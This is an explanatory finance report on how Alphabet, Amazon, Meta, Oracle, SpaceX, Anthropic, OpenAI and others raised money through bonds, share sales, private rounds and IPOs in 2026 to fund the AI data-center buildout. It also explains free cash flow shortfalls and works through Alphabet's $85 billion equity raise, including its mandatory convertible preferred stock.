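# How Wall Street funded the AI buildout in June 2026: bonds, share sales and IPOs

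## What happened on Wall Street in June 2026, and who raised how much?

The AI buildout is the effort to build data centers and equip them with chips and power to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Established technology companies first paid for it mostly with cash from older businesses such as advertising, online retail and software. During 2025 most of them also began to borrow heavily. By June 2026 they and a group of younger AI companies were raising money in nearly every way Wall Street offers: bonds in half a dozen currencies, new shares, private funding rounds and stock-market listings.

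*Wall Street Is Rushing to Fund the AI Bonanza* (Goldfarb, 2026) described the fundraising in The Wall Street Journal on June 8 and 9. Amazon had already sold bonds that year in US dollars, euros and Swiss francs, and was about to sell more in Canadian dollars. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had just announced that it would raise $85 billion by selling new shares and securities that convert into shares. It had also borrowed in six currencies, including through a 100-year sterling bond, and was preparing to borrow another $1 billion in California's municipal-bond market for energy. SpaceX (Elon Musk's rocket, internet and AI company), Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) and OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) were preparing to list on the stock market. Data-center developers were selling riskier bonds. AI cloud companies, which rent out AI chips and have no large older business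 to fund the purchases, were borrowing from banks and private lenders to buy the chips.

The article's main figures come from Dealogic, which tracks securities sales. They cover the hyperscalers, the five largest builders of cloud data centers: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies had issued $159 billion of bonds in 2026 by early June, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025 and $17 billion in 2024. According to Goldfarb, four big technology companies were expected to spend more than $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, a larger share of the economy than the railroad expansion of the 1850s.

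Many investors thought companies could overspend on the buildout, with the market later weeding out the losers, according to the summary of the Journal's reporting in NDTV's *Bond Issuance, Equity Raise And IPOs*. They were more immediately worried that so many new shares would push down the price of existing ones. The Journal named this as a possible cause of a sell-off in technology stocks the week before.

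Market prices gave little sign of alarm, though. Technology shares recovered on June 8, and those in the S&P 500 were up 31% for the quarter. Ayako Yoshioka, an investment strategist whom Goldfarb interviewed, expected that companies would eventually build too much and stock prices would fall, but she thought there was "still time to invest".

Bigger deals followed within days. Amazon sold C$14 billion ($10.04 billion) of Canadian-dollar bonds, a record for Canada's corporate bond market, according to Smith (2026), in *Amazon issues record-setting Canadian dollar-denominated corporate bond deal*. Alphabet had set the previous record, C$8.5 billion, a month earlier. SpaceX's shares began trading on June 12, after the largest stock-market debut in history, and the company completed the share sale on June 15. That same day, the chipmaker Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds, its first since 2021.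 Investors had ordered roughly $85 billion of them, according to Mealha (2026), in *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021*. Nvidia had at first planned to borrow $20 billion, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale* (2026).

### How a company sells shares and bonds

A share is a small part of a company's ownership. A bond is a piece of a loan to the company, and the lender can sell it to someone else.

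Shareholders have no right to get their money back. They gain if the company pays out profits or if the shares rise, and they are paid last if it fails. The company can't default on shares, even in a bad year. But selling new shares dilutes the existing owners, which means each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company. If a company with 100 shares sells 25 more, one share goes from 1% of the business to 0.8%. Whether its owner ends up poorer depends on how the company uses the cash, because a smaller part of the business can be worth more than before if the business grows enough.

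A company that sells a bond promises to pay interest on fixed dates and repay the whole sum at the end, whether or not its data centers earn anything. The yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the price paid. Investors keep trading bonds after the first sale, and when a bond's price drops, its yield rises because the next buyer pays less for the same payments. Investors judge how much a company pays for its riskiness by comparing its bond's yield with that of a government bond of the same maturity. They call the difference the spread and quote it in percentage points or basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. Amazon's longest Canadian bond, which runs for 30 years, had a spread of 1.10 points, or 110 basis points, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Sells C$14 Billion in Bonds, Sets Canadian Record*. So Amazon pays about C$11 million a year more than a government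 would on every C$1 billion it borrowed for 30 years.

Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay their debt. The upper half of the scale is investment grade, for safer borrowers, and the lower half is high yield, also called speculative grade or junk. Investors don't always agree with the agencies. Oracle, a software company that is becoming a cloud provider, has an investment-grade rating, but Goldfarb found that its bonds traded more like the highest-rated speculative-grade bonds.

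Mandatory convertible preferred stock, which falls between a bond and a share, pays a fixed dividend and must turn into ordinary shares on a set date. The capital-markets magazine IFR reported that Oracle sold $5 billion of it in February 2026 with a dividend of 6.5% a year. Alphabet sold the same kind of stock in June.

An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. A listed company can sell more shares all at once, in a follow-on offering, or gradually at market prices, through an at-the-market program. The size of such a program is the most the company can sell under it, and the company may sell less.

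In most of these sales, banks act as underwriters. They collect orders, help set the price, buy the securities from the company for slightly less than that price and resell them to investors, keeping the difference as their fee. According to Alphabet's share prospectus, the public paid $355.1982 for each Class A share in June, of which the banks kept $3.4573, or just under 1%. Bond fees are much lower as a percentage. IFR reported that banks earned $84.7 million, or about 0.23%, on the $37 billion of dollar bonds that Amazon sold in March.

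Underwriters usually also get an over-allotment option, known as a "greenshoe" in market slang, which lets them buy extra securities at the offer price soon after the sale. In SpaceX's IPO, this option was worth more than most entire IPOs. The company first sold 555.56 million shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion, and the banks could buy up to 15% more. Banks with such an option can sell the extra shares to investors from the start. If the price then falls, they can buy the shares they owe in the market, which supports the price, and if it rises, they buy them from the company at the offer price. SpaceX rose 19% on its first day, so the banks used the option in full, bringing the total raised to $85.7 billion (Saini, 2026, *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe*).

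A company can also sell securities privately to investors it chooses, which is called a private placement. Berkshire Hathaway, the insurance and investment group, bought $10 billion of Alphabet's shares in a private placement. Funding rounds of unlisted companies like Anthropic and OpenAI work the same way, except that the securities have no public market price.

### Who had raised what by the end of June

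Amazon borrowed the most. It raised about $37 billion in the US bond market on March 10 and €14.5 billion ($16.8 billion) the next day, Tracy reported for Reuters. In May it raised another 2.82 billion Swiss francs ($3.6 billion), according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sells Swiss Franc Bond Offering in Record Six Parts* (2026), and in June it made the Canadian sale. Together these sales raised about $67 billion. That is consistent with Fortune's (2026) total of $92 billion for the year, which includes another $25 billion sale on July 7.

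Alphabet raised $31.5 billion from bonds in February, by Tracy's figures. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors at the start of June that it had issued about $20 billion more since the end of March, according to the transcript in Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026). Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) reported that Meta raised that amount in a single sale on April 30. Oracle also raised $25 billion in a single sale in February. Orders for Oracle's bonds peaked at $129 billion, a record according to Advisor Perspectives' *Meta Looks to Raise as Much as $25 Billion* (2026).

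The two AI developers' totals include money that was promised earlier or is still conditional. Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round on May 28, but $15 billion of it was investment that hyperscalers had already promised. OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of "committed capital" on March 31, which investors had promised but not necessarily paid. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) explained that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion commitment depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, the round comes to $87 billion.

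In the table, "received" means the company had completed the sale. Alphabet's entries come from *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026), a summary by its law firm, Cleary Gottlieb. SpaceX's entries come from the company's own notice, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

| Company | Channel | Amount | Date (2026) | Status at the end of June | Source |
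|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Bonds | About $52bn | February to May | Received | Tracy; Google |
| Alphabet | Shares and mandatory convertible preferred stock, sold to the public | $40bn | June 4–5 | Received | Cleary Gottlieb |
| Alphabet | Private placement with Berkshire Hathaway | $10bn | June 4 | Received | Cleary Gottlieb |
| Alphabet | At-the-market program | Up to $40bn | From the third quarter | Planned | Cleary Gottlieb |
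| Amazon | Bonds | About $67bn | March to June | Received | Fortune |
| Meta | Bonds | $25bn | April 30 | Received | Bloomberg |
| Oracle | Bonds | $25bn | February | Received | Advisor Perspectives |
| Oracle | Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $5bn | February | Received | IFR |
| Oracle | At-the-market program | $20bn | No fixed date | Planned, as of early June | IFR; Goldfarb |
| Nvidia | Bonds | $25bn | June 15 | Announced, with price and size final | Reuters |
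| SpaceX | IPO | $85.7bn | June 15 | Received | SpaceX |
| Anthropic | Private funding round | $65bn | May 28 | Announced; includes $15bn promised earlier | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Private funding round | $122bn | March 31 | Announced; $35bn conditional | OpenAI; Bloomberg |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | IPOs | Not yet known | Later in 2026 | Planned | Goldfarb |
| CoreWeave | Shares and debt | More than $20bn | January to early June | Received | Goldfarb |

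CoreWeave, a former bitcoin miner with a speculative-grade rating, is the best known of the AI cloud companies. At one point in 2025, it was doubtful whether the company could sell bonds at all.

Adding up the amounts would count some money twice. Amazon borrowed $67 billion and promised up to $50 billion to OpenAI and $5 billion to Anthropic. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's round in the spring and borrowed $25 billion in June. Nobody can trace a particular dollar through a company's accounts, but part of what investors gave the big companies in the table clearly went, or will go, to the smaller ones.

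More fundraising was expected after June. Oracle (2026) had said in February that it would raise $45 to $50 billion over the year, and the table lists it at $30 billion. Days after its IPO, SpaceX was reportedly preparing to sell $20 billion of bonds (Ma, 2026, *Who needs rate cuts?*).

### Why the published totals differ

The reported total for Alphabet's raise rose twice in four days. Alphabet (2026) announced $80 billion on June 1. A day later, amid strong demand, Alphabet (2026) enlarged the public part, bringing the total to $84.75 billion, which most news reports rounded to $85 billion. By June 4 the underwriters had used their over-allotment options, and Cleary Gottlieb put the total at $90 billion.

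All three figures include the $40 billion at-the-market program, under which Alphabet had not yet sold any shares. It did not expect to start before the third quarter, and it planned to use the proceeds mainly to change how it meets taxes on employees' share awards. Without the program, the three figures are $40 billion, $44.75 billion and $50 billion. The $50 billion is the amount Alphabet received: $20.7 billion from ordinary shares, $19.3 billion from the convertible stock and $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway.

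Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* also called $50 billion the number that matters to investors, but calculated it differently. It started from the original $80 billion and subtracted only the $30 billion of the program that it attributed to the tax change, so its figure matches the cash received by coincidence.

Dealogic's $159 billion total for the hyperscalers' bonds matches the sum of the individual deals: $52 billion from Alphabet, $57 billion from Amazon before its Canadian sale, and $25 billion each from Meta and Oracle. That leaves practically nothing for Microsoft, the only hyperscaler that had also stayed out of the bond market in 2025. Amazon's C$14 billion Canadian sale almost immediately raised the total to about $169 billion. By September, the five companies had issued more than $200 billion of debt in 2026, according to figures from the data company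 LSEG published by Euronext.

Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers*, published shortly before SpaceX's listing, gave a much larger number for the same five companies: $255.34 billion, based on data from S&P Global Market Intelligence. The number is larger mainly because Axios counted equity as well as debt. But bonds of $169 billion, Alphabet's $50 billion and Oracle's $5 billion of convertible stock add up to only $224 billion, some $31 billion less than Axios' total. The most likely explanation is that Axios included some or all of Alphabet's at-the-market program, although it gave no breakdown, and other kinds of debt, such as bank loans, could also account for the difference. If the program was included, part of the $255 billion had not actually been raised.

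Bloomberg's data showed that companies in the United States sold $251 billion of shares in 2026 through June 26, a record for a first half and the most widely reported figure. Quartz (2026) named Alphabet's $85 billion sale and SpaceX's IPO as the two deals behind it. S&P Global (2026) counted $307.7 billion for the full six months, which was not a record in its data because the first half of 2021 reached $376.1 billion.

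Both can be right, because they seem to include different things. S&P Global includes $41.9 billion of convertible securities and $23.4 billion raised by SPACs, shell companies that list and then look for a business to buy. Without these, its total for 2026 drops to about $242 billion, close to Bloomberg's. Leaving out SPACs would also lower the 2021 total considerably, since they were most popular then, which may explain why 2026 ranks first in one ranking and second in the other.

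The same arithmetic casts doubt on Quartz's description of the Alphabet deal. If Bloomberg had counted all $85 billion of that deal and $86 billion for SpaceX, only $80 billion would remain for every other share sale in the country. S&P Global found about $135 billion of other sales, even without SPACs and convertibles. So Bloomberg probably counted only the shares Alphabet had already sold. S&P Global left out the program, and it also left out the Berkshire Hathaway shares because it excludes private placements by listed companies. Its tables list Alphabet's equity raise at $40 billion, less than half of the $90 billion in Cleary Gottlieb's summary.

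Sources give three different sizes for SpaceX's IPO. Renaissance Capital (2026), a research firm that follows IPOs, recorded $75 billion, the amount before the over-allotment option. SpaceX reported gross proceeds of about $85.7 billion. S&P Global lists $86.2 billion, which matches 638.9 million shares at $135 each. The choice of figure affects comparisons of totals for the whole IPO market, because SpaceX makes up more than half of them. The accounting firm EY, cited in Fortune (2026), put US IPOs at $128 billion for the half-year, while S&P Global put them at $153.3 billion. SPACs explain nearly all of that difference.

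Dealogic has the broadest count of equity sales. *AI drives global ECM surge in 1H26* (2026), published by Dealogic's owner, ION Analytics, puts equity capital markets (ECM) sales at $729.4 billion worldwide in the first half of the year, including $442 billion in the Americas. The total covers more than AI funding. Technology companies and SpaceX together accounted for around 41% of it, or some $300 billion, and not all of that was for data centers. It also includes private-equity firms' sales of stakes they already owned, where the cash goes to the seller rather than the company.

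These counts cover only public share sales, so they exclude the $65 billion that Anthropic and the $122 billion that OpenAI raised from private investors. Neither company had listed its shares yet when S&P Global published its tally on July 12.

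## Why did such profitable companies need outside money?

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital expenditure, the money it spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Profit can be much higher than free cash flow because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years it is used. If a company pays $6 billion for chips that should last six years, its cash drops by $6 billion at once, but its profit drops by only $1 billion a year, a charge called depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation for the quarter was $8.4 billion, while its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion.

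A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet could have avoided this by building more slowly, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing," as quoted in Axios' *Alphabet seeks $80 billion to fund AI buildout*.

### Alphabet's cash, step by step

When Alphabet announced its share sale on June 1, it gave most of the figures needed to work out the gap between its cash from operations and its planned spending. Operations had brought in $174 billion in the year to March 2026. The company planned capital expenditure of $180 to $190 billion for 2026 and expected to pay about $30 billion in taxes on employees' share awards. When employees receive shares, Alphabet pays their income tax in cash and gives them fewer shares. Accountants don't treat these payments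 as an operating cost, so they aren't deducted from the $174 billion.

Alphabet (2025) declared a quarterly dividend of $0.21 a share in late 2025. At that rate, a year of dividends costs an estimated $10 billion, based on the roughly 12.3 billion shares implied by the earnings figures in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

| Step | Amount | What is left |
|---|---|---|
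| Cash from operations, year to March 2026 | $174bn | $174bn |
| Capital expenditure, middle of the 2026 plan | −$185bn | −$11bn |
| Taxes on employees' share awards | −$30bn | −$41bn |
| Dividends | −$10bn | −$51bn |

So Alphabet was about $51 billion short before any share buybacks. By early June it had raised about twice that, with $52 billion from bonds and $50 billion from shares. Some of the extra money was presumably for 2027, when Alphabet expected capital expenditure to "significantly increase".

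This estimate compares one year's income with the next year's spending, and Alphabet's income was growing. Operations brought in $127.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 13% more than a year earlier. But capital expenditure grew faster, to $132 billion over the same nine months, and in July Alphabet raised its plan for the year to between $195 and $205 billion, as S&P Global (2026) reported. That would require another $63 to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. If operations bring in about $52 billion that quarter, as they did a year earlier, free cash flow for 2026 will be between minus $15 billion and minus $25 billion. Share taxes and dividends would add some $40 billion to the shortfall.

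Growth can also use up cash. Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% in the third quarter, but its cash from operations fell 13%, to $42.3 billion. Tax payments, bills that customers had not yet paid and a growing stock of unsold goods all contributed. Alphabet had begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, which probably explains why its inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. In the third quarter, it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares, and did not buy back any shares.

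### Four of the five hyperscalers had turned negative

Amazon had the largest shortfall. Its operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September 2026, 29% more than the year before, but its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026). Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.12 billion in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*, 2026), its first negative quarter since it went public in 2012 (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's First Negative Free Cash Flow Quarter Since Its 2012 IPO*, 2026). *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta's shares fell sharply even though its earnings at first looked strong.

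Oracle's free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion in the three months to August, after $28.5 billion of capital expenditure, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). These figures imply that operations brought in about $23 billion, more than the quarter's revenue of $19.3 billion. The most likely explanation is that customers paid in advance for computing they had not yet received. Oracle planned to spend $90 to $95 billion in its fiscal year to May 2027, but no more than $70 billion of that was to be its own cash after customers' contributions, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of its September call with analysts.

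Microsoft was the exception because its free cash flow stayed positive. It spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter and expected to spend about $170 billion in the calendar year, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from the $200 billion it had planned in February and the $128 billion it spent in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

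| Company | Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Spending plan for 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Year to September | $168.3bn | $210.7bn, after sales of property and incentives | −$42.4bn | About $220bn | Amazon; D'Innocenzio |
| Alphabet | July to September | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn | $195–205bn | Rijo; S&P Global |
| Meta | July to September | About $32.8bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn | $135–145bn | EconoTimes |
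| Oracle | June to August | About $23.1bn | $28.5bn | −$5.4bn | $90–95bn (year to May 2027) | 24/7 Wall St.; 龙 |
| Microsoft | July to September | More than it paid in cash for property and equipment | $45.2bn, including leased assets | Positive | About $170bn | Herrera |

These figures cover different periods, and Alphabet's would look better over a full year. Its free cash flow for the 12 months to September was still positive, at $19.7 billion, but that total includes the last quarter of 2025, before its spending exceeded its income.

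Without Oracle, the plans total $720 to $740 billion, compared with the Journal's figure of more than $670 billion in June. Alphabet and Amazon expected to spend considerably more in 2027. Amazon's management said so on its October call, according to another Chinese report, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026).

Companies can cut planned spending more easily than they can get out of signed contracts. By the end of September Alphabet had promised to buy $924.4 billion of goods and services, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. It had also signed $130.5 billion of data-center and energy leases that had not yet started. Together these commitments equal about six times the cash its operations generated in the year to March, though the payments are spread over many years. Alphabet also guaranteed $98.5 billion of payments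 for other companies' data centers and power equipment, which it has to make only if the companies responsible, such as a data center's tenants, fail to pay.

### Why spending comes years before revenue

A company needs land, a power supply, a building and cooling equipment before it can switch on a data center's first server. Alphabet planned to spend about 60% of its 2026 budget on servers and 40% on data centers and networking equipment. Once the servers are running, customers pay gradually as they use them.

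Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, spread evenly over two years of construction, and then earns $2.5 billion a year after running costs. It pays for itself four years after opening. If the company starts another one every year, it spends $5 billion in the first year and $10 billion in each later year. The data centers earn nothing in the first two years, $2.5 billion in the third, $5 billion in the fourth, and so on. The company has negative free cash flow for five years and needs $30 billion from elsewhere, even though every data center is a good investment. If it builds more each year, as the hyperscalers are doing, the shortfall is larger and lasts longer. If the chips wear out or customers leave before a data center has been open for four years, it won't earn back its cost.

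Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, made a similar argument on the September call, saying that each project produces strong free cash flow once it is running.

The companies' main evidence that customers will come is their backlog, the value of signed orders for services they have not yet delivered. In autumn 2026, the backlog was $677 billion at Microsoft, according to its earnings release, *FY27 Q1*. It was $664 billion at Oracle, $578 billion at Amazon's cloud business and $567.7 billion at Alphabet. The four backlogs total almost $2.5 trillion.

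Some of these contracts set a minimum payment. Herrera found in Anthropic's share prospectus that Anthropic has to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, however much computing it uses. But Microsoft still depends on Anthropic having the money, and part of Anthropic's cash comes from investors. If Anthropic ran out of money, Microsoft would have only a claim on whatever was left.

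A backlog also doesn't guarantee that the money will arrive soon. In June Alphabet expected about half of its $460 billion backlog, or about $230 billion, to become revenue within 24 months. It planned to spend well over $360 billion in those two years. Oracle expected about half of its backlog to become revenue within 36 months. Revenue also depends on finishing the data centers. Microsoft spent less than analysts expected in the third quarter partly because other companies delivered capacity to it late.

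The backlog measures revenue, and the company still has to pay for the equipment and electricity needed to fulfill the orders. Alphabet's total also includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture that is not fully independent because Google owns a minority stake in it. Whether AI revenue will cover the cost of the buildout depends on what these customers can earn.

### Choosing between cash, debt and shares

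A company's own cash is the simplest source of money. It costs no interest and leaves the owners' stakes unchanged. When cash runs short, a company can first stop buying back shares, as Alphabet did in the third quarter. Cutting the dividend would save Alphabet only about $10 billion a year and would probably upset shareholders.

Debt lets existing owners keep all future profits after interest, which companies can usually deduct from their taxable income. But the payments are due even in bad years, and more debt relative to earnings can lower a company's credit rating, which makes later borrowing more expensive.

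Selling shares avoids debt repayments but permanently dilutes the existing owners. Berkshire Hathaway paid $10 billion for some 28.6 million Alphabet shares, or 0.23% of the company, at agreed prices of about $350 a share. At the third quarter's rate of profit, Berkshire's share of Alphabet's earnings is about $240 million a year. If Alphabet had instead borrowed the $10 billion at 5%, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would pay $500 million a year in interest, or about $395 million after the saving on US federal tax.

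On these numbers, selling shares cost the other owners less than borrowing would have. The difference in cash is even larger because Alphabet pays out only a small part of its profit. Dividends on those shares come to about $24 million a year. But if Alphabet's profit rises by about two-thirds, Berkshire's part will exceed the after-tax interest on a bond, and its claim will continue after the bond would have been repaid. So selling shares is most attractive when their price is high compared with profits, and worst for the existing owners if the investment succeeds on a very large scale.

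Alphabet was not near any obvious borrowing limit. Its total debt in June was just over $100 billion, equal to about seven months of its cash from operations. But it had raised more than $85 billion of that in a single year, and it said it was selling shares to fund its investments "in a balanced way" while keeping a healthy balance sheet. Selling shares in June left it more room to borrow later, which matters because it expects to spend more every year.

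Oracle had less choice. Its bonds already traded like speculative-grade debt, and it could have lost its investment-grade rating if it had raised all the money through bonds. This helps explain its sale of convertible stock and its plan to sell ordinary shares.

Meta had sold no shares by the end of June, but EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) described a proxy filing (a document sent to shareholders before a vote) that discussed a possible need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

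### How Microsoft stayed out of the bond market

Microsoft's businesses earned enough to cover its buildout. Its operating profit in the third quarter was $45.9 billion, slightly more than its capital expenditure. It also returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in dividends and buybacks. Its spending grew by 30% over the year, compared with 114% at Alphabet.

Microsoft also shifted its spending toward short-lived assets such as chips. These made up about 75% of its capital expenditure, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese report on its results. Chips start earning revenue soon after Microsoft installs them, while a new building may take years to bring in any, but Microsoft will have to replace the chips sooner.

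Some of Microsoft's advantage comes from letting others build data centers. Its capital expenditure includes assets acquired through finance leases, which it pays for over time, as with a loan. It also rents capacity from outside companies, which have to fund construction themselves. Some of Microsoft's data centers may therefore have been built with borrowed money, even though Microsoft stayed out of the bond market.

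Microsoft's shares rose about 2.5% in late trading after it reported on October 28, while Amazon's fell 7% after it reported a day later. Thoelcke (2026) concluded in *Why Microsoft Was Rewarded for Spending Less on AI* that Wall Street was distinguishing between companies that used their own cash and those that borrowed or sold shares. That may be part of the reason, but Amazon had also missed analysts' forecasts and given a cautious outlook for the holidays. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected free cash flow to remain positive through the fiscal year ending in June 2027, although she expected capital expenditure to exceed $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026.

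### How long the shortfall could last

Hyperscalers' debt had grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, according to a fairly optimistic estimate given in November by Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco (Brill, 2026, *Who pays for the AI revolution?*). Over the same period, their annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) had grown by $323 billion, or about 88 cents for every extra dollar of debt.

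The debt looks manageable by this comparison, but EBITDA leaves out depreciation, which for these companies is the cost of chips and buildings wearing out. The debt figure may also be incomplete. Brill noted that companies were raising significant amounts through special purpose vehicles, separate companies that borrow against particular assets, and that this borrowing stays off the hyperscalers' balance sheets.

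Invesco expected the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to hit a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and become positive again by 2029. By Brill's count, the companies had sold about $229 billion of bonds in 2026 by late November, so another year of borrowing at that pace would cover the 2027 shortfall. But the recovery depends on slower growth in capital expenditure and higher income from operations. Brill cited a projection that EBITDA would grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, more than doubling in three years.

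Invesco may own bonds of the companies Brill discusses, so it could benefit from other investors' confidence in them. Still, he didn't recommend buying everything on offer. He expected the bonds to get cheaper as more companies competed for money, and Invesco was holding back some cash to buy them later.

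## How did Alphabet's $85 billion equity raise work?

Alphabet's equity raise had four parts. It sold the public ordinary shares and a security that converts into shares in 2029, sold more ordinary shares privately to Berkshire Hathaway, and set up an at-the-market program to sell additional shares later. The total was $85 billion at pricing on June 2, and the program made up almost half of it.

| Part | Announced on June 1 | Priced on June 2 | After over-allotment options |
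|---|---|---|---|
| Class A and Class C shares | $15bn | $18bn | $20.7bn |
| Depositary shares (convertible preferred stock) | $15bn | $16.75bn | $19.25bn |
| Private placement with Berkshire Hathaway | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| At-the-market program | Up to $40bn | Up to $40bn | Up to $40bn |
| Total | $80bn | $84.75bn | $89.95bn |

Only the public sales grew, first when Alphabet set the prices and again when the underwriters used their over-allotment options in full. Davis Polk, the underwriters' law firm, says in *Alphabet $90 Billion Equity and Equity-Linked Offerings* that the public sales together were the largest follow-on offering in US history and that the at-the-market program was the largest ever.

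The parts of the raise were mostly independent. If investors had rejected the convertible stock, for example, Alphabet could still have sold the ordinary shares and taken Berkshire's $10 billion.

### The ordinary shares and Berkshire's price

Alphabet has three classes of ordinary shares with the same claim on profits but different voting rights. A Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has ten, and a Class C share has none. A Class B share becomes a Class A share if its owner sells it. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own 89.4% of the Class B shares, which gives them about 52.7% of all votes.

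Alphabet split the new shares almost evenly between Class A and Class C, so only about half of them carry votes. If the founders keep their Class B shares, they will retain control, with about 52.4% of the votes after the convertible stock converts into ordinary shares.

Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) for the ordinary shares lists June 2 closing prices of $361.85 for Class A shares and $358.39 for Class C shares. The public offer prices were 1.8% lower, at $355.1982 and $351.8018. Companies usually offer a discount like this to attract enough buyers for a large sale.

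Berkshire paid $351.81 for each Class A share and $348.20 for each Class C share, about 1% less than the public. The discount saved Berkshire about $100 million but cost Alphabet almost nothing, because selling the same shares to the public would have meant paying the banks a fee. After that fee, Alphabet received $351.74 for each Class A share in the public sale, seven cents less than Berkshire paid.

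Berkshire also accepted some disadvantages. It agreed to its price by June 1, before anyone knew how the public sale would go. Its shares were unregistered, so it couldn't freely resell them in the United States, although Alphabet gave it some rights to have them registered. Alphabet (2026) noted that Berkshire had been building its stake since the third quarter of 2025.

### How the convertible preferred stock works

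Each share of the preferred stock has a face value of $1,000, formally called its liquidation preference. Alphabet deposited these shares with the financial-services firm Computershare and sold depositary shares to the public. Each depositary share cost $50 and represents one-twentieth of a preferred share. Investors can trade the depositary shares on Nasdaq. The preferred stock is split equally into two series. Series A converts into Class A shares, and Series B converts into Class C shares.

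The stock pays a dividend of 6.25% a year, or $62.50 for each $1,000. Alphabet pays it quarterly, and the first payment was smaller because it covered only about ten weeks. By May 2029, a holder should have received 12 payments totaling about $184. An investor who put $1,000 into Class A shares at the offer price would receive about $7 over the same period if the dividend stays at its current $0.22 a quarter.

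In exchange for the higher income, holders give up part of the gain if Alphabet's share price rises. Each preferred share must turn into ordinary shares around May 15, 2029, and the number depends on the average share price over 20 trading days shortly before then. Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) for Series A sets out the rule:

- If the average price is below $355.11, roughly the June offer price, the holder gets 2.8160 Class A shares.
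- If it is between $355.11 and $444.05, the holder gets $1,000 divided by the price, so the shares are worth exactly $1,000.
- If it is above $444.05, which is 25% higher than the offer price, the holder gets 2.2520 shares.

So holders bear the full loss if the share price falls, gain nothing from the first 25% increase in the share price, and get about 80% of any gain beyond that. The table compares $1,000 of Series A stock with $1,000 of Class A shares bought at the offer price. It assumes Alphabet pays every dividend in cash and keeps its ordinary dividend unchanged, and it excludes taxes and any return from reinvesting dividends.

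| Class A price in May 2029 | Shares received for $1,000 of Series A | Value of those shares | Value with dividends | $1,000 of Class A shares, with dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 2.8160 | $845 | $1,029 | $852 |
| $400 | 2.5000 | $1,000 | $1,184 | $1,134 |
| $500 | 2.2520 | $1,126 | $1,310 | $1,415 |

At $300, the dividends exceed the loss on the shares. Series A buyers lose money only if the price ends below about $290, or 18% under the offer price. They do better than buyers of Class A shares at any price up to about $418, and worse above it.

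A holder can convert early, but this is rarely attractive because the holder then gets only 2.2520 shares, whatever the share price, and gives up the remaining dividends.

Alphabet can pay the preferred dividend in ordinary shares instead of cash, valued at 97% of their recent market price. It can skip a dividend, but the unpaid amount accumulates. Until Alphabet has paid that amount or set the money aside, it generally can't pay dividends on ordinary shares or buy them back. If it misses six quarterly dividends, the preferred holders can elect two directors. If Alphabet fails, the preferred holders are paid after its lenders but before ordinary shareholders.

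The main attraction for Alphabet is that it never has to repay the $19.25 billion in cash. With a convertible bond, holders would choose repayment over shares if the share price fell, and Alphabet would still owe the debt. Holders of mandatory convertible stock must accept shares, and Alphabet reports the stock as equity.

The preferred dividends cost about $1.2 billion a year, though, or $3.5 billion in total by May 2029, and unlike interest they don't reduce Alphabet's taxable income. They already show up in its results. Xinhua reported net income of $26.47 billion for the third quarter, of which $26.17 billion went to ordinary shareholders. The difference of $0.3 billion matches one quarter's preferred dividend.

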